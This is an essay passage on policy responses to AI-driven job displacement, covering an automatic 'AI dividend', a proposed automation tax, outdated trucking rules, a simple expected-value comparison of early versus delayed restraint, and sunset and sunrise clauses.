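Critics of early commitments argue that a government should be able to break a bad promise. Semafor's *Debatable* presents the disagreement over an "AI dividend", a payment to every American that would start automatically when the economy reached certain conditions. Its sponsor, the New York legislator Alex Bores, calls it insurance and wants to act before a few companies have captured the gains. Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute replies that mass unemployment is still speculative. He expects people to move into other work, and estimates that paying every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year.

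Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* describes a rule that has outlived its purpose. American truck drivers who stop on the road must put warning triangles behind their vehicles. A driverless truck can't do this, so a company might have to pay someone to ride along just to do it. Regulators could allow warning lights instead, but they haven't yet, and some unions want to keep the old rule. Frazier considers this pure waste, but for the drivers it is one of the few rules that slow automation, and it works only because nobody designed it for that purpose.

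Supporters of Rep. Greg Casar's tax can answer the charge that it comes too soon by citing the computer scientist Serena Booth, whom Casar quotes. She says the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. That holds only if companies use little AI except to replace people. If AI mostly helps accountants and nurses work faster, companies could buy a lot of it while unemployment stayed low. The tax would then raise plenty of money by making useful tools more expensive, although its lowest rate would limit the damage.

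Whether to wait before restraining automation depends on how far people trust a later government to act. Suppose there is a one in four chance that automation will cause severe displacement, and that restraint causes a loss of 4 units whenever it starts. Restraint that starts now prevents 20 units of harm, but only in the severe case, so the expected gain is 1 (a quarter of 20, minus 4). If the government waits until it knows whether displacement will be severe, restraint prevents only 12 units of harm, but the government imposes it only if needed. The expected gain is then 2 (a quarter of the difference between 12 and 4). Waiting is therefore better if the later government is certain to act, but binding it to restraint now is better if there is less than an even chance that it will.

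A rule that takes effect only when harm appears could combine the advantages of both, provided the right measure triggers it. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* favours policies that lawmakers can adjust as the effects become clearer. It warns that Congress could waste money by overreacting or leave workers unsupported by preparing too little.

Frazier would make laws easier to correct with sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless the legislature renews it. The drawback is that a government with a stake in automation could drop a restraint by doing nothing. Repealing a permanent American law usually requires both houses of Congress and the president, but any one of the three can normally end an expiring law by refusing to renew it. Frazier concedes that sunset clauses also fail when legislators promise a serious review to win votes and later make the law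 permanent without one.

He also suggests sunrise clauses, which delay a law until the agency enforcing it is ready. California's privacy agency missed its legal deadlines for writing rules, and a court postponed enforcement of those rules. An automation tax would need trained auditors and reliable records, so a sunrise clause is a sensible precaution. But a government that didn't want the tax could keep it from ever taking effect by understaffing the agency.
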